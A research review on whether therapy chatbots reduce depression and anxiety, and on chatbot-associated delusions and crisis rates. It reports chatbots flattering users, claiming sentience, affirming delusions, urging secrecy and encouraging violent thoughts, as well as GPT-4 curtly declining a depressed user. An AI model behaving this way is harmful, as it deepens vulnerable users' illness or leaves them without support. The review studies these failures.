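Developers design therapy chatbots to deliver a recognised treatment, usually cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to question unhelpful thoughts and change what they do. Older ones, such as Woebot, follow a script of replies written in advance. Developers can check every reply beforehand, but the program responds poorly to messages they did not foresee. In the first trial of Woebot, students who used it for two weeks became less depressed than students who only received information (d ≈ 0.44), but no less anxious, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*.

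Newer therapy chatbots use language models, which can reply to any message. Their developers train the model on example therapy conversations, or add software that detects signs of a crisis and screens the replies. General assistants such as ChatGPT also have safety training, but their makers did not build them to provide therapy. Most people who turn to AI for emotional support use a general assistant, so evidence that a therapy chatbot helps its users may not apply to them.

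### The Therabot trial

*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known trial of a newer therapy chatbot. The researchers recruited 210 American adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to Therabot, a language model trained on therapy dialogues prepared by experts, and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks, the Therabot group received daily prompts to use the chatbot. For the next four, they could keep using it without prompts.

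National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that after four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the waiting-list group, on a scale from 0 to 27. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. The effect on anxiety was large at both four weeks (d = 0.84) and eight weeks (d = 0.79). The effect on worries about weight was large at four weeks (d = 0.82) but smaller at eight (d = 0.63).

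Heinz and colleagues note that a fall of five points is clinically meaningful. Therabot users' scores fell by six points on average, but that was only 3.5 points more than the fall in the waiting-list group, so it would be wrong to credit Therabot with the whole improvement. An average difference of less than five points can still matter, because the five-point threshold is for judging one person's change.

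During the trial, staff read Therabot's replies after it had sent them and contacted participants when something was wrong. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The trial therefore does not show how participants would have fared with the chatbot alone, and a company that released such a chatbot to millions of people could hardly supervise it so closely.

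Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), describes participants' trust in Therabot as comparable to trust in a mental health professional. The researchers compared participants' ratings of their bond with Therabot to ratings from a separate sample of psychotherapy outpatients. Nobody in the trial was assigned to a human therapist, and a similar bond doesn't establish that Therabot works as well as one.

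### What a waiting list does to the result

Comparing users with people on a waiting list accounts for improvement that would have happened anyway. People on Therabot's waiting list improved more than 40% as much as its users did.

But people on a waiting list miss everything else that comes with treatment, such as attention, a daily routine and the expectation of getting better. They also know they are missing it, which may affect how they rate their symptoms. Waiting may also make them worse. They signed up hoping for help, and *How Placebo Needles Differ From Placebo Pills?* warns that disappointment can produce a nocebo effect, in which people do badly because they expect to.

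With an active control, such as a workbook or a general chatbot, both groups get some of that attention and hope. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* cites an estimate that, in face-to-face supportive therapy, nearly a third of the improvement in depression came from natural recovery and nearly half from general factors such as attention. Suppose patients improve by ten points, with three from natural recovery, five from general factors and two from the treatment's specific techniques. They would improve by seven points more than people on a waiting list, but by two points more than people given an activity that provides the same attention and hope. Both figures are correct, but only the second measures the effect of the techniques alone.

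In trials of psychotherapy for depression, being on a waiting list instead of receiving usual care made a difference of 0.29 standard deviations, according to *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*. This is about as large as the average effect of chatbots on depression, but it can't simply be subtracted from that average because only some chatbot trials used waiting lists.

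### Compared with a workbook or with ChatGPT

McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*. They gave 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression either Limbic Care, a CBT app built on language models, or a digital workbook with the same lessons and exercises. Participants could use the one they were given as much or as little as they liked for six weeks.

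| Over six weeks | Chatbot app | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Total time spent | 61 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Fall in depression (0 to 27) | 2.7 points | 2.7 points |
| Fall in anxiety (0 to 21) | 2.5 points | 3.1 points |

The researchers, some of whom worked for the app's maker, had predicted that the app would reduce symptoms more. A company has little reason to exaggerate a result like this one. But an hour over six weeks is a small dose of therapy, and the app might have done better with more guidance. Anxiety fell more among people who chose its "guided sessions" more often, but they may have been more motivated.

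It is harder to say whether either product worked, because everyone in the trial received one. McFadyen and colleagues argue that both groups improved more than people on waiting lists usually do. But the waiting-list group in the Therabot trial improved by almost exactly as much on the same depression questionnaire, in only four weeks. Those participants may have started out more ill, which would have left them more room to improve, but the similar result is still a reason for caution.

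*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot with ChatGPT. For three weeks, 44 people had sessions with ChatMind, which guides users towards small practical steps, 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 used neither. Relative to the group that used neither, depression scores on one questionnaire fell by 0.47 standard deviations with ChatMind and 0.44 with ChatGPT. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression questionnaire.

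This suggests that a general assistant can help as much as a therapy chatbot, but the trial was far too small to establish it. Kuta and colleagues had planned a sample large enough to detect only a very large effect. The third group was also effectively a waiting list, since its members got ChatMind after the three weeks.

### The results taken together

Meta-analyses combine trials to estimate an effect more precisely than any single trial can. The largest recent one is *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026), with 39 trials. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) had only 15 studies but separated scripted chatbots from language models, and also separated different kinds of control group. The table shows the difference in improvement between chatbot users and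 the comparison group in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets. Positive numbers mean that chatbot users improved more.

| Chatbots and comparison | Source | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chatbots, any control | Sohn and colleagues | 0.31 (0.17 to 0.46) | 0.28 (0.05 to 0.51) |
| Scripted, any control | Du and colleagues | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) |
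| Language models, any control | Du and colleagues | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) |
| Scripted, waiting list or no treatment | Du and colleagues | 0.29 (0.01 to 0.57) | 0.09 (−0.42 to 0.59) |
| Scripted, self-help reading | Du and colleagues | 0.24 (−0.98 to 1.45) | 0.21 (−0.42 to 0.83) |

An effect of 0.31 means that the average chatbot user ends up less depressed than about 62% of the comparison group. The evidence for anxiety is less consistent. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* (2026) reports that CBT chatbots had an effect of 0.40 on depression but almost zero on anxiety.

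The estimates for language models are higher than those for scripted programs, but they come from only three trials for depression and five for anxiety, and the intervals range from serious harm to a very large benefit. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (2025), which covers adolescents and young adults, similarly reports a potentially large effect of generative chatbots that was not statistically significant. In the larger analysis by Sohn and colleagues, only about eight of the 39 trials used chatbots that generate their own replies, and some of those predate ChatGPT, so the estimate of 0.31 mainly reflects older technology.

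Scripted chatbots did about as well when compared with self-help reading as when compared with no treatment, which is not what one would expect. But so few studies used self-help reading that the interval for that comparison includes chatbots being much worse or much better than reading. Du and colleagues had too few language-model trials for depression to analyze them separately by type of control.

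Sohn and colleagues found larger effects on depression among people with a disorder or raised symptoms than among the general public.

Few trials have followed people for long after treatment. Therabot's advantage had not faded after eight weeks, but participants could still use it. APsA's *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?* reports that an earlier meta-analysis by Zhong and colleagues (2024) found effects on depression of 0.25 to 0.33, but that these had shrunk and were no longer significant three months later. The summary of that meta-analysis in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (2026) suggests that only two of its 18 trials had a three-month follow-up, so a small lasting benefit is still possible.

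### What two weaker designs can tell us

Ash is a therapy chatbot made by Slingshot AI. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users for four weeks. Satisfaction with life rose from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10 and sleep quality from 4.38 to 5.02. People also left home slightly more often and were no more likely to believe they had special abilities, a possible warning sign of delusions.

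The study had no comparison group. People often download such an app during a bad spell, so some improvement was likely whatever they did. They also joined between January and June, when longer days in much of the world could have improved sleep and drawn people outdoors. Van Swearingen and colleagues acknowledge that the changes may reflect natural recovery, but they also compare the gain in sleep quality with that of patients taking medication. That comparison means little because we don't know how users would have slept without Ash.

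The study also included only people who were still answering questions in the app at week four. It therefore left out anyone who quit because Ash didn't help or who became too ill to continue, so the absence of harm in the results is weaker evidence that Ash is safe. Two of the four researchers worked for Slingshot, a third received a stipend from it and the fourth disclosed compensation or funding from it. These ties are a reason to want an independent trial, but the lack of a comparison group would be just as serious a problem without them.

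A pilot in Afghanistan had a better design but very few participants. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 60 women to three groups of 20. One group talked for an hour to GPT-4 instructed to listen supportively and without judgement, another talked to GPT-4 without instructions, and the third was put on a waiting list. A week later, combined anxiety and depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 42, had fallen by 2.6 points in the supportive GPT-4 group, but had risen by 3.2 points in the plain GPT-4 group and by 1.7 in the waiting-list group.

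The rise with plain GPT-4 is weak evidence that it did harm. It was statistically significant, unlike the rise on the waiting list, but the two rises differ by only 1.5 points, and with 20 women in each group the margin of error on that difference is roughly 3.5 points either way. The plain GPT-4 group also had the lowest scores at the start and finished level with the waiting list, which could easily happen by chance. There is stronger evidence that the supportive version did better than the waiting list (d = 0.74), though that group began with the highest scores and so had the most room to improve. Neither chatbot could remember earlier messages in the conversation, so neither represents current products well.

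### How chatbots reply to people in distress

The Afghan pilot does show one way a general chatbot can fail someone. When a participant said she was depressed, plain GPT-4 replied that it was "unable to provide the help that you need" and suggested a professional or a trusted person. The supportive version also recommended a professional, but first acknowledged how she felt and offered to keep talking. GPT-4's cautious answer might have been good advice in a country with plenty of therapists, but Sahab and colleagues report that Afghanistan had about one psychiatrist for every 430,000 people in 2016, and that many Afghans disapprove of discussing such problems even with family.

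A chatbot can also be too accommodating. CBT requires a therapist to question a patient's beliefs, but general assistants tend to side with the user. This is most dangerous when the belief is a delusion or the user is planning suicide. Van Swearingen and colleagues cite research from 2024 and 2025 in which many general-purpose models failed safety tests and responded inadequately to people in crisis. However, those models are now old, and Van Swearingen and colleagues make a rival product, which gives them an interest in reporting such failures.

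*Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (2026) reports that leading models still show substantial gaps in safety and consistency when tested on psychiatric tasks, particularly over several turns of conversation. This is serious because people seldom announce a crisis in one clear sentence. Someone might mention losing a job, say a few messages later that their family would be better off without them, and then ask about the dose of a medicine. A model that would respond well to an open statement of suicidal intent could miss the connection between these messages.

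Safeguards may help prevent harm. Limbic Care directs users to crisis services when it detects signs of danger, and users rated only one of 1,222 conversations as harmful. A therapist who reviewed that conversation judged the chatbot's behaviour benign. But users are not always good judges of harm, since they may well call a conversation helpful when the chatbot has confirmed a false belief of theirs.

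### When the alternative is no care

Supporters of therapy chatbots argue that it is unfair to compare them with good human therapy, because most people who need therapy don't get it. Kuta and colleagues cite an estimate that 23% of people with depression receive minimally adequate treatment in high-income countries and 8% in poorer ones. Others wait for months, cannot afford it or would prefer to manage alone. For them, a small improvement from something cheap and available at night could be worthwhile, and the total benefit across millions of people could be large.

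If people would otherwise get no treatment, it is right to compare chatbot users with untreated people. The attention and hope that an active control would cancel out then count as part of what the chatbot provides. A waiting list only approximates this comparison, because people outside a trial have not been promised help and then made to wait for it. But self-help books and workbooks are also cheap and available. The case for chatbots over these rests mainly on people being more willing to use them and on that extra use eventually improving their health. The Limbic trial supports only the first of these claims.

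Benefits may also be smaller outside trials, where nobody sends reminders. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (2026) reports that up to 96% of people drop out of digital programs that have no human guidance, but predicts that generative chatbots will hold people's interest better. Chatbots might also make people put off seeing a therapist. In the Limbic trial, however, both app users and workbook users said they were more likely to try human therapy at the end than at the start. This was only a stated intention, and the participants had agreed to take part in a study about mental health.

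The argument is weakest for people who are severely ill. McFadyen and colleagues excluded anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm, and Du and colleagues excluded studies of people at risk of suicide or with psychotic disorders. Going without care and getting a bad reply from a chatbot are both most dangerous for these people, and the average results of these trials cannot be used to compare the two risks.

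## Can chatbots cause or worsen delusions?

Trials of therapy chatbots provide little evidence about people prone to psychosis, so researchers rely on individual cases, chat logs and patient records. Based on this evidence, chatbots likely strengthen delusions in some people who are already becoming ill. The evidence that chatbots make healthy people delusional is much weaker, because nobody knows whether those people would have become delusional without a chatbot.

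### Four different claims

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can include delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thinking. The press uses "AI psychosis" for at least four claims, which differ on what would have happened if the person had never used a chatbot.

| The chatbot... | Without the chatbot, the person would have had... |
|---|---|
| starts a delusion in a healthy person | no delusion, then or later |
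| triggers a delusion in a vulnerable person | no delusion yet, though something else might have triggered one |
| strengthens an existing delusion | a milder or shorter delusion |
| merely features in a delusion | much the same illness with a different theme |

The psychiatrist John Torous and two colleagues have proposed a similar scheme, which he explains in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026). A chatbot can be the "amplifier" of existing symptoms or the "object" of a delusion. It can also be a "co-author", helping to build a story that leads someone to take risks. Torous's example is a British teenager who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot encouraged his belief that he was an assassin.

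Their remaining role, the "catalyst", covers anyone who develops symptoms without a history of psychotic illness. This group includes both healthy people and vulnerable people who have not yet been ill. The difference matters because a chatbot does less harm by bringing on an illness two months early than by causing one the person would never have had.

Most reported cases involve delusions, often with grandiose or manic features, but seldom hallucinations or disorganised thinking. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) therefore prefer the term "AI-associated delusions" in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*.

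### An old pattern and a new warning

People have long had delusions about new technology. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 account of patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, in one case through invisible wires. Later patients had delusions about radio, television, satellites and the internet. Psychiatrists do not usually conclude that television causes psychosis, and some delusions may likewise involve chatbots only because chatbots are now common.

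In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), he was concerned that the conversations seem so real and that few people understand the technology, which leaves room for paranoid explanations. One of his hypothetical examples was a patient who stayed up all night with a chatbot, devised a plan to save the planet and emailed it to Al Gore.

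The commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* accepts that chatbots differ from books and films in an important way because they reply to the user. A psychiatrist can truthfully tell a patient that the television is not talking to them, but cannot say the same of a chatbot.

### Two patients with no history of psychosis

In *You're Not Crazy* (2025), Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) published the first detailed clinical case. Their patient, a 26-year-old medical professional who had worked with language models and understood them well, began using GPT-4o after a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call. She asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

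She spent another sleepless night pressing ChatGPT for information and told it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace her brother, but it also listed traces he had left online and wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it told her, "You're not crazy." Hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that she could communicate with her brother. Her delusions disappeared after treatment with antipsychotics.

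She had never had psychosis or mania, so her case fits the definition of the catalyst role. But she had depression and anxiety, took a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, had hardly slept and described a long-standing tendency towards magical thinking. The case is better evidence that a chatbot can help trigger a delusion in a vulnerable person than that it can start one in a healthy person.

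Her relapse does not settle whether ChatGPT contributed to her delusions. Doctors sometimes test whether a drug causes a reaction by stopping it and starting it again, but her chatbot use was not the only thing that changed. After she left hospital, her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she went back to ChatGPT. Three months later she lost sleep while travelling and the delusions returned. Any of these changes could have contributed. By then ChatGPT was running GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues write that the second episode arose largely without its encouragement. They still conclude from the logs that the chatbot helped to form her delusions the first time.

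Psychiatrists in Denmark have described a man in his twenties with fewer risk factors. He had no personal or family history of mental illness, used no drugs and slept about eight hours a night, according to his smartwatch. While working on his master's thesis, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT affirmed these beliefs and urged him to keep them from people who would not understand. He recovered after a short hospital stay without taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and seven months later he was well and working full-time.

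This is the strongest published case for a chatbot starting a delusion in a healthy person. The patient and his psychiatrists believe he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT. However, he was under great strain because several relatives were seriously ill, and his final diagnosis was a manic episode. Bipolar disorder often begins in early adulthood, and seven months without symptoms is too short to rule it out.

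In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, by contrast, psychiatrists considered the chatbot one of several influences on their patient and not the primary cause.

### What 19 people's chat logs contain

Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 people that show such exchanges in much more detail. Nine of the logs included pseudoscientific theories, such as methods of travelling faster than light, and all 19 users at some point treated the chatbot as sentient. The chatbots encouraged this by claiming or implying sentience in 21% of their messages, and they described the user or the user's ideas as having grand significance in 37.5%.

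More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. The figure is just over 70% when each participant counts equally, so the people with the longest logs seem to have received proportionally more of it. But the researchers defined sycophancy broadly enough to include summarising what the user had just written, which chatbots did in 36% of messages and which any good assistant might do. Without a comparison group, these logs also cannot show whether chatbots flatter heavy users who aren't delusional just as often. If they do, sycophancy alone could not explain why these 19 people became delusional.

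The researchers also found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message. Such messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to send them.

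The chatbots' replies to violent thoughts are more worrying. The researchers confirmed 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about other people. The chatbots encouraged the thoughts in a third of cases and discouraged violence in only a sixth. This is what Torous means by a co-author, and it would be dangerous even if the delusion had begun without a chatbot.

### What patient records add

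Records from a whole hospital system include patients who never contacted a journalist or a support group. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region (described in Petrova, *AI and mental health*, 2026). They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings in more than ten million notes written between September 2022 and June 2025, and found them in the notes of 126 patients. The researchers judged that chatbots might have harmed 38 of these patients, 11 of whom had delusions. Another 32 had used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

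*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, from December 2022 to April 2026. The researchers found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes included relevant mentions of AI. They judged that 28 had AI psychosis and 17 had used AI without apparent harm. The other 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes did not mention any conversations with a chatbot. Delusions of this last kind seem about as common in these records as harmful conversations, which is a reason not to count every delusion about AI as an effect of using it.

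Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, a significantly higher share than in the other groups. The raters classed the chatbot as an amplifier, meaning that it worsened an existing illness, in 18 of the 28 cases, which must include at least seven of the first-episode patients. The chatbot acted mainly as a catalyst, co-author or object in at most ten cases.

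First episodes may be common in this group because people are more easily influenced before they have learned to recognise their symptoms. But first-episode patients also tend to be younger, and younger people use chatbots more. Doctors may also ask more about recent events when someone becomes psychotic for the first time.

Searches like this miss many cases. Staff rarely ask about chatbots, patients may not mention them, and the Danish search would have missed a note that named only Gemini or Replika. The Danish student told emergency staff that some of his ideas had developed in conversations with ChatGPT, but nobody asked him more about it. His psychiatrists learned how large a part ChatGPT had played only after he read a newspaper article about such cases and contacted the journalist.

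The searches also include some cases that should not count, because a note can mention a chatbot and a delusion without showing that one affected the other. The Danish researchers included any case in which a chatbot had potentially contributed to symptoms, and their criteria covered delusions that were merely about a chatbot. In both studies, raters had to infer the chatbot's role from notes staff had written for other purposes.

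These errors bias the count in opposite directions, and nobody knows how large they are, so we can't use 38 out of 54,000 to estimate how often chatbots harm psychiatric patients. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the Danish cases "the tip of the iceberg". Torous expected a wave of such patients at his Boston clinic, but it never came, and he is comfortable saying that chatbots very rarely act as a catalyst. Both men rely largely on impressions. Many affected people may never see a psychiatrist, and those who do may not blame the chatbot.

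### Did GPT-4o make such cases more common?

Most of the Vanderbilt cases date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. The researchers highlight this because GPT-4o was more sycophantic than earlier models. But about 23 of the 40 months they searched came after the release, so we would expect more than half of the cases to fall in that period even if cases had not become more frequent.

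Chatbot use also grew. If patients used chatbots three times as much, on average, after the release as before it, about 80% of cases would fall after it even if every model were equally risky. The study's abstract reports only that a majority of cases did.

Clinicians also became more likely to record such cases. Press reports about chatbots and delusions multiplied in the spring and summer of 2025, and Østergaard attributes part of the rise in the Danish notes to greater awareness among staff. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists later described their experiences to the New York Times. One was a Vanderbilt psychologist who had seen seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI. Some of these patients may also be among the 28 in the records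 study, so the two reports shouldn't be treated as independent.

It is also unclear how many of the Vanderbilt patients used GPT-4o, since the word "ChatGPT" identified only 15 of the 28. GPT-4o may still have been unusually dangerous, and it did badly in tests with simulated users. A sudden fall in new cases when OpenAI withdrew it would be better evidence if chatbot use and awareness kept growing, since neither trend could explain the fall.

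### When the illness comes first

Heavy chatbot use could also be an early sign of psychosis. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma, who helped report the UCSF case, describes a patient with bipolar disorder who showers a lot at the start of a manic episode. The showers don't cause the mania. Similarly, someone who is becoming manic may sleep less, have racing thoughts and want to talk at four in the morning, when only a chatbot is available. Someone who is becoming paranoid may ask a chatbot about strangers on the bus because they no longer trust their friends.

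A patient's history does not always rule out the possibility that the psychosis began before the chatbot use. The Danish student began his intense conversations about a month before his family noticed a change in him, but psychosis often develops gradually, and people may have odd ideas for months before anyone else notices. The UCSF patient had already lost a night's sleep when she first opened ChatGPT.

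Mental illness may also lead to chatbot use that makes the illness worse. Torous gives the example of a patient whose mental illness is under control until a romance with a chatbot keeps them awake all night and away from other people. Sarma thinks a chatbot might worsen an episode or bring it on sooner. He thinks one is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but he doesn't rule it out.

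### How might a chatbot strengthen a delusion?

In *Delusions by design?*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) compared about 15 cases, many from the press, and found three recurring themes: spiritual revelation, a sentient or godlike AI, and love for a chatbot. People often started with practical tasks and gradually became preoccupied with a single subject. The researchers suggest that sycophancy and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations strengthened people's convictions. People with psychosis also tend to see intentions where there are none, and a program that writes like a person may encourage this. The researchers conclude that the evidence suggests chatbots reinforce delusions rather than cause new cases of schizophrenia. Their article in The Lancet Psychiatry, which Augustin and colleagues summarise, covers 20 cases from the press and describes a similar progression. Press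 accounts often lack a full medical history, so they can't reliably show who was healthy beforehand.

Augustin and colleagues describe three chatbot behaviours that could combine into what they call an "amplification spiral". If a man writes that his neighbours have him under surveillance, the chatbot may adopt his vocabulary and refer to "the surveillance" as if it were a fact, agree that he is right to be worried, and add details from his own life, perhaps by connecting the neighbours with the divorce he mentioned last week. In one case reported in the press, a man asked ChatGPT to check a restaurant receipt for hidden messages, and it claimed to find references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol.

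The material a chatbot adds may matter more than its agreement. In the political experiments described earlier, one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, while validation alone did not. New connections suggested by a chatbot could also lead someone to an outlandish belief in small steps, which the Bayesian model of delusional spirals leaves out. But nobody has tested this in people with delusions.

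Another explanation depends less on what the chatbot writes. Torous points out that people in these cases often stay up all night and withdraw from others, which can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. Video games or an online forum could in principle have the same effect. Pierre and colleagues add that people may come to prefer a chatbot to friends who would challenge their beliefs, or may treat it as a superhuman intelligence.

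### Tests with simulated users

It would be unethical to let a chatbot encourage real patients' delusions as an experiment, so several teams have tested chatbots on simulated users. All the models tested in *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tended to perpetuate delusions, but later results are more varied.

In the study by Nicholls and colleagues, a researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who becomes convinced that the world is a computer simulation. GPT-5 went along with him for 116 turns, took the name Anima and claimed to be conscious. The team then tested five models with all of this conversation, its first 50 turns or none of it as context, presenting Anima's side as the model's own replies. Human raters scored each model's replies to a set of worrying messages from Lee.

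GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave riskier replies, which tended to get worse as the conversation history grew longer. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 gave safer replies and intervened more strongly when the history was longer. A test using only a short conversation would therefore have understated the difference between the models. Some replies from the two safer models acknowledged earlier mistakes so that Lee would not feel betrayed when the chatbot stopped agreeing with him. The results also show that developers can build chatbots that resist a delusion even after a long conversation in which they appear to have encouraged it.

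Lee's messages were fixed, however, so the experiment could not show how a user would respond. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) tried to simulate the user's side too. They chose 1,166 people who had posted at least 100 times in Reddit forums on subjects such as paranoia, hallucinations and feelings of unreality. A language model imitated each person's writing, using five of their posts as examples, and talked to a chatbot for 34 turns. A classifier then scored the simulated user's messages from 0 to 1 for language associated with delusions.

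The scores rose during these conversations, but not when the simulated users imitated people from forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering. When the researchers gave the chatbot the current score before each reply, the scores fell instead. So the chatbot's replies affected what the simulated user wrote next. But a language model imitating a worried person may just go along with the chatbot, whereas a real person might get bored, talk to someone else or stop for the night. The classifier was also trained on posts from the same forums, so its scores may partly reflect the topic of conversation. The researchers describe the simulations as stress tests, not as a guide to what happens to patients.

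More recent tests are longer and cover more models. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) followed 15 models through 30 simulated days of emerging psychosis and found four patterns of response. *DelusionEval* (2026) reports that none of the earlier tests it reviewed used conversations from real users. Even a more realistic test would measure only what a chatbot writes, so it could not show whether a person becomes ill.

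### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The competing explanations make different predictions, which researchers could test in real users.

| Main explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The chatbot agrees too readily | A less agreeable chatbot leaves people less convinced after the same hours of use |
| The chatbot adds new material to the delusion | A chatbot that agrees but adds nothing does little harm |
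| People lose sleep and company | Limits on night-time use help, whatever the chatbot writes |
| The illness drives the chatbot use | Symptoms appear before heavy use, and stopping makes little difference |

Dated chat logs would help establish the order of events, especially alongside medical records and sleep data from a phone or watch. Sarma's group at UCSF is inviting psychiatric patients to share their logs to compare them with what doctors know about the patients' health. To find out whether heavy chatbot use is more common among people who become psychotic, researchers would also need to ask every patient with a first episode of psychosis about chatbots, and ask the same questions of healthy people of similar age and background.

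Even then, something else could be causing both the chatbot use and the illness. Østergaard has called for controlled experiments, and an ethical experiment would try to reduce harm. Researchers could recruit patients who have had psychosis and already use chatbots, then randomly assign half of them to a version that notices signs of delusion and stops elaborating on them. If that half had fewer or milder relapses than the rest, that would be good evidence that ordinary chatbots make existing illness worse. The trial would not show whether chatbots can make a healthy person delusional. If that happens as rarely as Torous believes, no trial of practical size could detect it, and researchers would have to look for it in the records of whole populations.

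## How common are mental health crises among chatbot users?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a typical week, about one ChatGPT user in 670 shows explicit signs of planning or intending suicide, and one in 1,400 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. Because so many people use ChatGPT, hundreds of thousands of users may be in crisis at any time. Many of them would have been in crisis without a chatbot, but nobody has yet made the comparison needed to show how many.

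### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI published three estimates in October 2025. More than one billion people now use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), so the last column applies these estimated rates to one billion users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week at one billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
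| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

Some people show more than one kind of sign, so the rows can't be added together. The last column is based on rates from 2025, which may be out of date because OpenAI has since changed its models and safeguards.

To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of the signs in each category, asked outside clinicians to review them, and used a detection system to look for the signs in real conversations. When a condition is rare, even a low error rate can distort the count. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are in crisis. A system that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else would flag 900 people correctly and 999 by mistake. The estimate would be 1,899, almost double the true number. OpenAI acknowledges this problem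 but gives no error rates for its system.

The system also misses people. The 0.15% figure for suicide counts only users who gave explicit signs, while the share of messages includes implicit ones. Someone who only hints at suicide, or never mentions it to ChatGPT, is not counted in the 1.5 million.

### Are there newer figures?

Companies have published little since then on how common these crises are. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new safeguards but gives no new rates. In Anthropic's published tests of how well Claude responds to people at risk, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of multi-turn scenarios, but the tests do not measure how many users are at risk.

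*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports rates for Ash, the therapy chatbot described earlier. Four of the six researchers worked for Ash's maker. They had a language model check 20,000 real conversations four times each for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. In the first 10,000 conversations, they counted any flagged at least once, which gave 576. In the second 10,000, they counted only those flagged at least three times, which gave 224. The two batches came from different months, but the stricter rule probably explains most of the drop.

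Two psychologists then read the 276 conversations from the first batch that Ash's own safety system had not flagged and found no sign of risk in 231. A company can therefore report a rate two or three times as high as another's just by choosing a looser rule. Ash's rates also can't be compared with ChatGPT's, because Ash's are based on conversations instead of people, and people come to Ash for help with mental health.

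### How many people would be in crisis anyway?

In the US government's 2024 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 1.8% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. This is 12 times OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15%, but it covers a whole year. If each of those adults had a plan for one week of the year, about 0.035% of adults would have one in any given week. If each had a plan for four weeks, the weekly figure would be about 0.14%, almost the same as OpenAI's.

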